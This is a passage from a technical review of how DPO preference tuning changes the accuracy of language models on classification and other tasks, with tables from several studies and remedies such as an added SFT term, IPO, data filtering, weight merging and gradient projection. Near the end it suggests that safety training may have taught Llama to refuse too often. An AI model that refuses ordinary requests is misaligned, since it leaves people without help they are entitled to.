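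The results for Mistral-Nemo are similarly modest. Its macro-F1 was 0.810 after SFT and averaged 0.811 after DPO across nine values of β, with a best of 0.816. Three of the nine scores were below the SFT score, although the paper's text states that all nine were above it. Training for too long lowered macro-F1 much more than any choice of β did. With an earlier set of 260 pairs, it was 0.801 after two epochs and 0.651 after ten.

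A Netflix experiment gives stronger evidence that label-derived pairs can improve more than the threshold. In *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment*, Ziabari, Chan and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to predict from a user's viewing history whether the user would play something from a row of recommendations or skip it. The two outcomes were equally common, but before training, the model predicted "play" three times as often as "skip". After DPO on pairs containing only the labels, the ratio of "play" to "skip" predictions was 0.70 and macro-F1 was 28% higher.

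Balancing the predictions alone did not produce that gain. Two prompts that brought the untrained model's ratio to 0.90 and 0.79 raised macro-F1 by only 0.8% and 4.2%. These are relative changes because Netflix did not publish the scores, so a 28% gain would, for example, raise a score of 0.50 to 0.64. SFT on bare labels raised macro-F1 by only 12%, which is surprising because the SFT and DPO losses differ little when there are only two labels. The paper does not report learning rates or training lengths, so SFT may have changed the model less.

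### Pairs that contain reasons

Some researchers build pairs from explanations that end in a label. The response format matters for such pairs. Gupta and colleagues compared a model that had learned to write only the label with one that wrote its analysis first. They then applied DPO to both models, using pairs in which each response contained an analysis.

| Model | Macro-F1 after SFT | Macro-F1 after DPO |
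|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.781 | 0.699 |
| Analysis, then label | 0.771 | 0.789 |

The label-only model was learning from responses in a format that it did not use, and the comparison contains no run with bare-label pairs, so it cannot show whether DPO harms classifiers that output labels without explanations. Errors rose from about 302 to 406. The published figures imply that the separation between the classes fell from about 1.6 to 1.1, so a shifted decision threshold does not explain all of the drop in accuracy.

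At Netflix, Ziabari and colleagues ran both versions. For the reasoned pairs, a larger model wrote one argument for "play" and one for "skip" in every case, and the chosen response was the one that matched what the user did. They then tested each trained model with two prompts, one asking for a bare label and one asking for reasons first. The table shows the change in macro-F1 relative to the untrained model with the bare-label prompt.

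| Training | Bare-label prompt | Prompt for reasons |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on labels | +12.2% | +11.1% |
| SFT on reasons | −15.8% | +11.4% |
| DPO on labels | +28.4% | +20.4% |
| DPO on reasons | +23.4% | +23.6% |
| SFT and DPO on labels | +30.6% | +19.4% |
| SFT and DPO on reasons | +25.7% | +32.2% |

DPO on bare labels clearly helped a model that had learned to write bare labels, so the drop in accuracy that Gupta and colleagues found does not always occur. Models often did worse when the prompt did not match their training. For example, after SFT on reasons, the bare-label prompt made the model predict "play" more than ten times as often as "skip".

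When the formats matched, adding reasons raised the best model's gain only from 30.6% to 32.2%. One explanation is that it is easy to write a plausible argument for either outcome. In a separate check, the researchers started with 1,246 pairs of opposing arguments and kept the 960 in which neither side misstated the facts. The model needs to learn which factually sound argument tends to match people's behaviour. The final model came within 0.1% of the macro-F1 of Netflix's existing system, which relies on many hand-built features.

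### Long medical answers and clinicians' judgements

A preference is harder to interpret when each response contains several decisions. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, trained an eight-billion-parameter medical model to write its reasoning followed by a diagnosis and treatment plan. They kept a tenth of their 8,201 patient records for testing. For DPO, they used the dataset's reference answer as the chosen response and the SFT model's output as the rejected one.

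| Decision | Measure | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of infertility | Macro-F1 | 92.18 | 91.33 |
| Treatment method | Accuracy | 73.81 | 75.03 |
| Treatment method | Macro-F1 | 49.18 | 46.62 |
| Drug protocol | Accuracy | 63.70 | 60.90 |
| Drug protocol | Macro-F1 | 7.75 | 8.31 |
| Initial diagnosis | At least one cause correct | 87.45 | 41.29 |
| Initial diagnosis | All causes correct | 16.08 | 4.63 |

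For treatment method, accuracy rose but macro-F1 fell, which suggests the model did better on common treatments and worse on rare ones. The paper's text reports a 2.44-point rise in macro-F1, but its table shows a fall. The worst result was on initial diagnosis, a free-text field, where the share of answers with at least one correct cause fell by more than half.

Liu, Long and colleagues suggest that long passages of similar text in the two responses diluted the preference signal. The way they built the pairs may also have contributed. In 300 of the 1,678 cases in the preference dataset, the SFT model had chosen both the treatment method and the drug protocol correctly. DPO still trained the model to lower the probability of its own answer in those cases, although the two responses agreed on both decisions. The pairs therefore trained the model away from its own wording as well as its errors.

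Physicians also reviewed 100 cases to test whether higher automatic scores meant better answers. Without knowing the source of each answer, they compared those of the SFT model, those of a model trained by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and the treatment plans in the original records. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that here rewarded correct decisions. The GRPO model had higher automatic scores, with an average accuracy of 77.1% compared with 76.7% for SFT. Yet the physicians picked the SFT model's answer as the best in 51.2% of comparisons, the GRPO model's in 26.2%, and the original treatment plan in 22.7%.

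On a five-point scale, the physicians rated SFT slightly higher for reasoning (4.17 versus 4.08) and feasibility (4.21 versus 4.09), and found no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy. A model can therefore gain a little accuracy while giving answers that experts like less. These ratings may not apply to the DPO model, which the physicians did not review.

### A separate reward head

Instead of changing the probabilities of the labels, a developer can add a separate output that judges answers. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024), in *Would I Lie To You?*, proposed this out of concern that preference tuning harms the reasoning of small models. Their reward head takes the model's internal vector h at the end of a prompt and answer and, instead of scoring possible next tokens, computes one number:

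r = f(h) · w

Here f is a small neural network and w is a learned vector. To classify a text, the system scores the prompt with each possible label and picks the label with the highest r. The main version of the loss treats the chosen and rejected answers separately:

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(r_w) − ε log σ(−r_w) − (1 − ε) log σ(−r_l) − ε log σ(r_l)

The constant ε allows for some wrong labels in the data. With ε at 0.1, the loss is lowest when r_w is ln 9, or about 2.2, and r_l is about −2.2. Scores therefore stop growing once they reach these values. Zero also marks the boundary between good and bad answers, which it does not do in a Bradley-Terry reward model.

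In their main experiment, Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović trained the reward head together with the rest of a 551-million-parameter model. They added a conservative DPO loss, which allows for wrong preference labels. With ε at 0.25 and β at 0.6, the loss for each pair was lowest when the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's had grown by a factor of 3^(1/0.6), or about 6.2. For tasks with labels, the chosen response was the correct answer and the rejected one was usually a random wrong answer. The table gives average scores on GLUE, a set of mostly classification tasks, and on two other groups of tests.

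| Tests | After SFT | After joint training, by label probability | After joint training, by reward head |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 72.0 | 77.0 | 78.6 |
| Seven commonsense tests | 53.0 | 57.1 | 60.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 53.8 | 61.6 | 62.5 |

The middle column uses the model's ordinary probabilities, so preference training did not harm this small model as its developers had feared. It is less clear how much of the five-point gain on GLUE came from DPO. SFT lasted 6,144 steps, and the joint stage added 23,040 steps of 64 pairs each, or nearly 1.5 million pairs. No control model received the same amount of additional SFT. The reward head's loss also changed the shared parameters, so it may have improved the ordinary probabilities.

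Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović cite the base and chat versions of Qwen1.5 as evidence that alignment harms small models. At 0.5 billion parameters, the chat version scored lower than the base version on all three groups of tests, with GLUE falling from 41.9 to 39.8. At 1.8 billion, the chat version scored higher on GLUE (53.9 compared with 47.0) and less than a point lower on each of the other two groups. Turning a base model into a chat model involves supervised training and a new prompt format as well as preference tuning, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of DPO.

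They also trained reward heads on these four Qwen models while keeping every original parameter frozen, which guarantees that the models' ordinary answers do not change. The heads beat the models' own label probabilities by 4 to 12 points on GLUE but did 3 to 22 points worse on reading comprehension. A developer could use such a head for classification and the unchanged model for everything else, but would have to score every candidate label separately.

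## Methods for limiting the loss of accuracy

Researchers who accept that preference tuning can lower accuracy disagree about whether the loss is avoidable. It may be inherent in learning the preferences, in which case any remedy that protects accuracy must also weaken what the model learned from the pairs, or it may come from a flaw in the training that a developer can fix without weakening the preferences. A test of a remedy should therefore measure both accuracy and how well the model learned the preferences. It should also compare the remedy with a shorter or gentler run, because training less takes no extra work, and Kim and colleagues avoided most of Llama's loss of accuracy by using a random 5% of the pairs.

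### Smaller updates

A developer can limit how far DPO moves a model by lowering the learning rate, stopping earlier or adjusting β. The DPO loss and the reward margin are poor guides to when to stop, so it helps to measure accuracy on the task itself during training. Early stopping can't always prevent damage, because routing in Yuan's runs began to get worse within 20 updates.

Kruzhilov's experiments showed that the effect of β is hard to predict. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained three seven-billion-parameter models at 13 values of β, with 200 updates of four pairs per run, and tested them on 14 short probes of logic, arithmetic, output format, negation and resistance to false claims. Each probe's score is the log-probability per token of a right answer minus that of a wrong one, so the scores are probability margins, not task accuracy. The table shows some of the results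 for Mistral 7B.

| β | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | −0.65 | −0.23 | +0.16 | −0.06 | +0.04 | +0.15 | −0.02 | −0.38 |
| Negation | 3.59 | 3.75 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.66 | 3.67 | 3.17 | 2.02 |

Pollanen's evidence that the narrow band of positive logic scores marks a sharp transition is weak, though the broad pattern of lower scores at both ends is plausible. The scores from five runs at a β of 0.006 had a standard deviation of about 0.13, roughly as large as the positive scores. The +0.04 is the average of +2.38, −0.62 and −1.62 on the three logic probes, so the model favoured the wrong answer on two of them.

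Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K peaked at a β of 0.02, outside the range where logic scores were positive. For Llama 2, the logic score had a correlation of −0.91 with the reward margin across the 13 values of β, so choosing the β with the largest margin would have given a model that did badly on logic.

Pollanen also reports that a large β does lasting harm. Five runs at a β of 0.01 averaged a logic score of +0.29, while five others that spent 200 updates at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01 averaged −0.12. But the second group trained for twice as long, and no run spent all 400 updates at 0.01, so longer training could explain the difference.

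Pollanen treats a larger β as stronger pressure on the model to change, but it is usually read as weaker pressure. The reported reward margins support the usual reading if they include the factor β, as they normally do. Mistral's margin was 1.4 at a β of 0.0005 and 8.3 at a β of 0.1. Dividing by β gives log-probability gaps of 2,800 and 83, so the model changed much less at the larger β.

### An added SFT term

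Another approach is to change the loss. The most common change adds an SFT term on the chosen response, as Yuan did:

loss = DPO loss − α · log π_θ(y_w | x) / |y_w|

The number α sets the weight of the SFT term, which was 0.5 in Yuan's runs. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* that a larger β cannot replace this term because, for a given pair, β changes only the size of the DPO gradient, while the SFT term changes its direction.

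The earlier three-label example illustrates this. The reference model gives labels A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A is chosen, B is rejected and β is 0.1. If each label is one token, the first update pushes the label scores in these proportions:

| Source of the push | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| SFT term, α = 1 | +0.50 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Both | +0.55 | −0.35 | −0.20 |

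The DPO loss does not directly act on C, but the SFT term lowers both B and C. The next table adds the SFT term to the losses of the two tuned models from that example.

| Model | Probability of A | Probability of C | DPO loss | Total, α = 0.2 | Total, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.693 | 0.832 | 1.386 |
| Tuned, predicts C | 0.400 | 0.590 | 0.547 | 0.730 | 1.463 |
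| Tuned, predicts A | 0.904 | 0.074 | 0.547 | 0.567 | 0.648 |

The two tuned models have the same DPO loss, but the SFT term is lower for the one that predicts A. When the SFT term has a weight α of 0.2, the model that wrongly predicts C still has a lower total loss than the reference model. Its total loss is higher than the reference model's only when α is above about 0.66.

The balance between the two terms also depends on response length. At the start of training with these settings, the SFT term pushes up the log-probability of a one-token label 20 times as strongly as the DPO loss does, so training on bare labels with this combined loss is mostly SFT. For a 100-token response, the SFT term pushes only a fifth as strongly as the DPO loss.

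The best early evidence for the SFT term comes from *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* by Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024). They had Llama-2-70b-chat write 20 or 30 solutions to each training problem, then paired solutions that reached the right final answer with solutions that did not. For GSM8K, they set α to 1 and β to 0.1 and chose when to stop training by measuring accuracy on 1,000 problems held out from the training set. The table shows test accuracy in percent after one round.

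| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the SFT term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

Running SFT before DPO did not work as well as adding an SFT term to the DPO loss. DPO after SFT lowered accuracy by 4.9 points on GSM8K and 6.3 points on MATH compared with SFT alone. On GSM8K, plain DPO lowered the probability of the chosen solutions, while DPO with the SFT term raised it. SFT alone raised the probability of both chosen and rejected solutions, which may be why it was less accurate than DPO with the SFT term. After three more rounds of training with new solutions from the updated model, GSM8K accuracy reached 81.6%.

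Pang and colleagues built their preference pairs from the tasks they tested and did not measure conversational preferences or accuracy on unrelated tasks. Their result shows that the SFT term helps a model learn a task from correct and incorrect answers. It is weaker evidence that the term protects accuracy on a task missing from the training data. They also say the term may not be necessary when other models wrote the responses.

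Liu, Lu and colleagues came closer to testing whether an SFT term protects accuracy, because they trained a Gemma model on a general mixture of preference pairs. With a length-averaged SFT term at a weight of 0.2, accuracy on GSM8K was 49.9%, compared with 45.3% after plain DPO and 45.4% before either kind of training. On easy science questions, accuracy was 79.1% with the term, 75.7% after plain DPO and 75.0% before training. The term made almost no difference on harder science questions and basic programming. But plain DPO lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points on any of the tests, so there was little loss for the term to prevent.

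Adding the term caused no detectable loss in preference performance, though the test used a different weighting. In two sets of 150 comparisons, GPT-4 favoured the models trained with the term 56% and 54% of the time, which is within the range of chance. The method also has a proven guarantee that its shortfall in human reward, relative to any policy that the data cover well, shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of pairs N grows. That guarantee does not extend to a labelling task outside the data.

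Later evidence for the SFT term is less encouraging. Routing accuracy collapsed in Yuan's runs despite the term, and Li found no statistically significant gain from a variant that includes one. Yan and colleagues, who also propose an SFT term, warn of a trade-off between stabilising DPO and keeping it a method for learning preferences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the term as a ready-made setting in TRL, a software library for training language models, so it is at least easy to try.

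### DPO-Positive and IPO

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in *Smaug* (2024), penalises the model only when the chosen response becomes less probable than it was under the reference model. Let g be the change in the chosen response's log-probability minus the change in the rejected one's. The loss on a pair is

loss = −log σ(β[g − λ · max(0, log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_θ(y_w | x))])

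The number λ sets the size of the penalty. In the three-label example, the model that wrongly predicts C has a g of 3.18, and the log-probability of A has fallen by 0.223. Setting λ to 5 raises this model's loss from 0.547 to 0.595. That is still below the reference model's loss of 0.693, and λ would have to exceed 14 to raise it above that. The penalty is zero for the model that predicts A.

Unlike the SFT term, Pal and colleagues' penalty disappears once the chosen response regains its reference probability. They tested the method on mathematics and general benchmarks. The penalty is unlikely to preserve accuracy on a task outside the training data, because Yuan's model lost its ability to route questions even though it kept the average probability of its chosen responses.

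Azar and colleagues (2023) took another approach with identity preference optimization (IPO). Their concern, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains it, was that removing the reward model also removes a source of restraint, so DPO can end up giving nearly all probability to one answer. IPO replaces the DPO loss with

loss = (g − 1/(2τ))²

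Here τ is a positive constant, and the loss is lowest when g equals 1/(2τ). When τ is 0.1, the target is 5, which means multiplying the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's by about 148. Any increase beyond that raises the loss. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that in an experiment on a small artificial choice problem, IPO avoided overfitting that DPO was prone to.

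A bounded margin does not guarantee a correct answer. Chen and colleagues prove that a model can have zero IPO loss and still rank the rejected response first if the reference model favoured that response by more than the target. Like the DPO loss, the IPO loss also does not account for the probability of a third label. In the example, the IPO loss is essentially zero when A, B and C have probabilities of 0.400, 0.0016 and 0.598, but the model predicts C.

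IPO may also give up some preference performance. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reproduces chat results from earlier work in which IPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 11.8% for a Mistral model, compared with 15.1% for DPO, and 14.4% for a Llama 3 model, compared with 18.2% for DPO. These win rates do not measure whether IPO preserved more accuracy in return. Running IPO on Yuan's pairs would be one way to study whether a very large margin contributes to the loss in routing.

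### Removing difficult pairs

Gao and colleagues change the training data and keep the standard DPO loss. They argue that training on preference pairs that are too difficult for a given model makes it worse. Their method, Selective DPO, splits the pairs randomly into two halves, trains a model on each half with DPO, and records each model's loss on the other half. It does this for three random splits, so every pair has three validation losses. It then discards the half of the pairs with the highest average loss and trains on the rest, from easy to difficult.

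Selective DPO raised Mistral's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 28.9%, from 12.5% with plain DPO, and Llama's to 25.3%, from 15.5%. The effect on accuracy was mixed. Each cell below gives the scores after SFT, plain DPO and Selective DPO.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 40.7 / 30.4 / 14.5 | 59.8 / 57.4 / 59.3 | 60.3 / 60.5 / 58.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.4 / 82.8 / 80.4 | 73.9 / 74.1 / 74.1 | 71.7 / 73.5 / 74.0 |
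| Llama 3 8B | 50.6 / 54.8 / 48.8 | 63.8 / 63.5 / 64.0 | 63.1 / 66.2 / 64.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.9 / 44.4 / 43.7 | 70.8 / 71.2 / 70.9 | 65.3 / 68.2 / 67.5 |

Filtering restored most of what Mistral had lost on MMLU, but all four models did worse on GSM8K than after plain DPO. Gao and colleagues give two reasons for Mistral's sharp drop on GSM8K. Mathematical questions are often among the difficult pairs that the filter removes. The tuned model also often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the scoring program could not read. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised Mistral's score to 28.6%, still below its score after plain DPO.

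Filtering examples by difficulty improves chat scores but somewhat lowers accuracy in mathematics, so it is a poor way to limit the loss of accuracy. A developer who uses it should check whether the filter removes examples that resemble the downstream task.

Gao and colleagues found that difficult pairs still reduced Mistral's win rate when they raised or lowered the learning rate, so changing the rate was not a substitute for filtering. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs did not help either, which suggests that most of them were not simply mislabelled. Larger models could train on more of the difficult pairs, and the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a model with three billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. All these tests measured win rates, so they don't show how the learning rate affects accuracy.

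### Merging weights and projecting updates

A developer can also tune a model in the ordinary way and then average its parameters with those of the original:

θ_merged = (1 − w) · θ_before + w · θ_after

Merging the model trained with DPO and the original model, with a mixing weight w of 0.5, produces a model halfway between the two. The method needs no extra training, but it undoes part of every change DPO made, including the changes the developer wanted.

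Gradient projection tries to be more selective. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, first compute gradients on small samples of data that represent abilities worth keeping. They then remove from each DPO gradient g the part that lies along those directions:

g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg)

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the reference gradients. In two dimensions, if g is (3, 4) and the only protected direction is (1, 0), the projected gradient is (0, 4). A small step along it leaves the loss on the reference data unchanged to a first approximation. The projection also removes changes that would have lowered that loss, so it is designed to preserve an ability rather than improve it.

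The approximation holds for small steps but becomes less accurate as the parameters move, so Sun and colleagues recomputed the protected directions every five updates. They used 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones. For DPO, they trained on 10,000 pairs in which the chosen response was a refusal and the rejected one was unsafe.

The table compares their method with merging and with adding 10,000 general preference pairs to the training data. The safety score is the mean of four tests, which mostly measure refusals. AdvGLUE consists of classification tasks whose texts researchers have altered to mislead models. Each cell gives the score for Llama 3.1 8B, then for Qwen 2.5 7B.

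| Training | Safety | MMLU | IFEval | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 / 55.8 | 71.1 / 73.5 | 67.3 / 64.3 | 46.3 / 77.6 |
| DPO | 72.9 / 72.6 | 66.2 / 73.4 | 41.2 / 63.2 | 33.2 / 74.6 |
| DPO, then merging | 70.2 / 63.3 | 70.4 / 74.0 | 63.4 / 62.5 | 45.4 / 76.3 |
| DPO with general pairs | 56.5 / 60.9 | 71.4 / 73.2 | 64.5 / 62.9 | 50.3 / 76.7 |
| DPO with projection | 73.8 / 78.9 | 71.6 / 72.8 | 63.8 / 63.4 | 49.6 / 74.1 |

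For Llama, projection recovered all the accuracy lost to DPO on MMLU and AdvGLUE, without reducing safety. This is the best evidence here that a drop in accuracy is not always necessary to make a model safer. Merging recovered nearly as much accuracy and kept about three quarters of the safety gain. Adding general pairs gave the best AdvGLUE score but left the model less safe than before training.

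The results for Qwen are different. DPO lowered its AdvGLUE score by only 3 points, and projection did not recover them. Merging and general pairs each recovered more than half the loss, but each also removed more than half the safety gain.

Llama's lower scores may partly reflect refusals or changes in format. It lost 26 points on IFEval and 13 on AdvGLUE but only 5 on MMLU, which would fit a model that had learned to refuse too often. Sun and colleagues do not break the errors down by type. They also report no repeated runs, so small differences in the table could be noise.

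The headline measure averages relative changes, so it can exaggerate small gains on low scores. Llama's score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, rose from 1.9% before training to 3.05% after DPO with projection. This gain of about one percentage point counts as 61% in the average.

The results also depend on the reference data. After DPO, Qwen scored 1.6% on SimpleQA without projection, 1.9% when the protected direction came only from helpful answers, and 3.2% when it came from truthful answers. A developer who wants to protect a labelling task would probably need to include labelled examples of that task in the reference data. In the SFT experiments, the extra gradients lengthened training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, while training with added general data took more than four hours.

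### Which remedies beat training less

Researchers have tested few of these methods on classification. Sun and colleagues tested merging, general pairs and projection on AdvGLUE, and the results differed between their two models. Gupta and colleagues varied β and the number of epochs on a labelling task, but their pairs contained the task's own labels. Yuan's routing test is the most direct check of an SFT term on an absent task, but it included no run without the term. The main evidence for the SFT term and for filtering by difficulty comes from mathematics and general benchmarks.

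Even fewer studies compare these methods with simply training less. Kim and colleagues did so for Selective DPO, which did worse than training on a random 5% of the pairs. Pang and colleagues chose their stopping point by accuracy, but did not report how plain DPO compared after the same gain in preference accuracy. Sun and colleagues did not test a shorter run, and they leave comparisons at equal compute to future work.

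Merging is a rough substitute for that missing comparison, since a merged model has also moved only part of the way from its starting point. Projection did better than merging for Llama on safety, MMLU, IFEval and AdvGLUE. For Qwen, projection scored much higher on safety but 2.2 points lower on AdvGLUE. A proper test would be to save the plain DPO model at many points in training and plot its accuracy against its preference score. A remedy would be worth the extra effort only if it gave higher accuracy than plain DPO at the same preference score.

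A developer who needs preferred responses in conversation and accurate labels elsewhere in the system may not need any of these remedies. If DPO trained only a LoRA adapter, the software can switch the adapter off for labelling requests, which restores the original model exactly. A separate reward head on a frozen model also leaves the original answers unchanged. Neither option helps when the same response must be both well written and correct.
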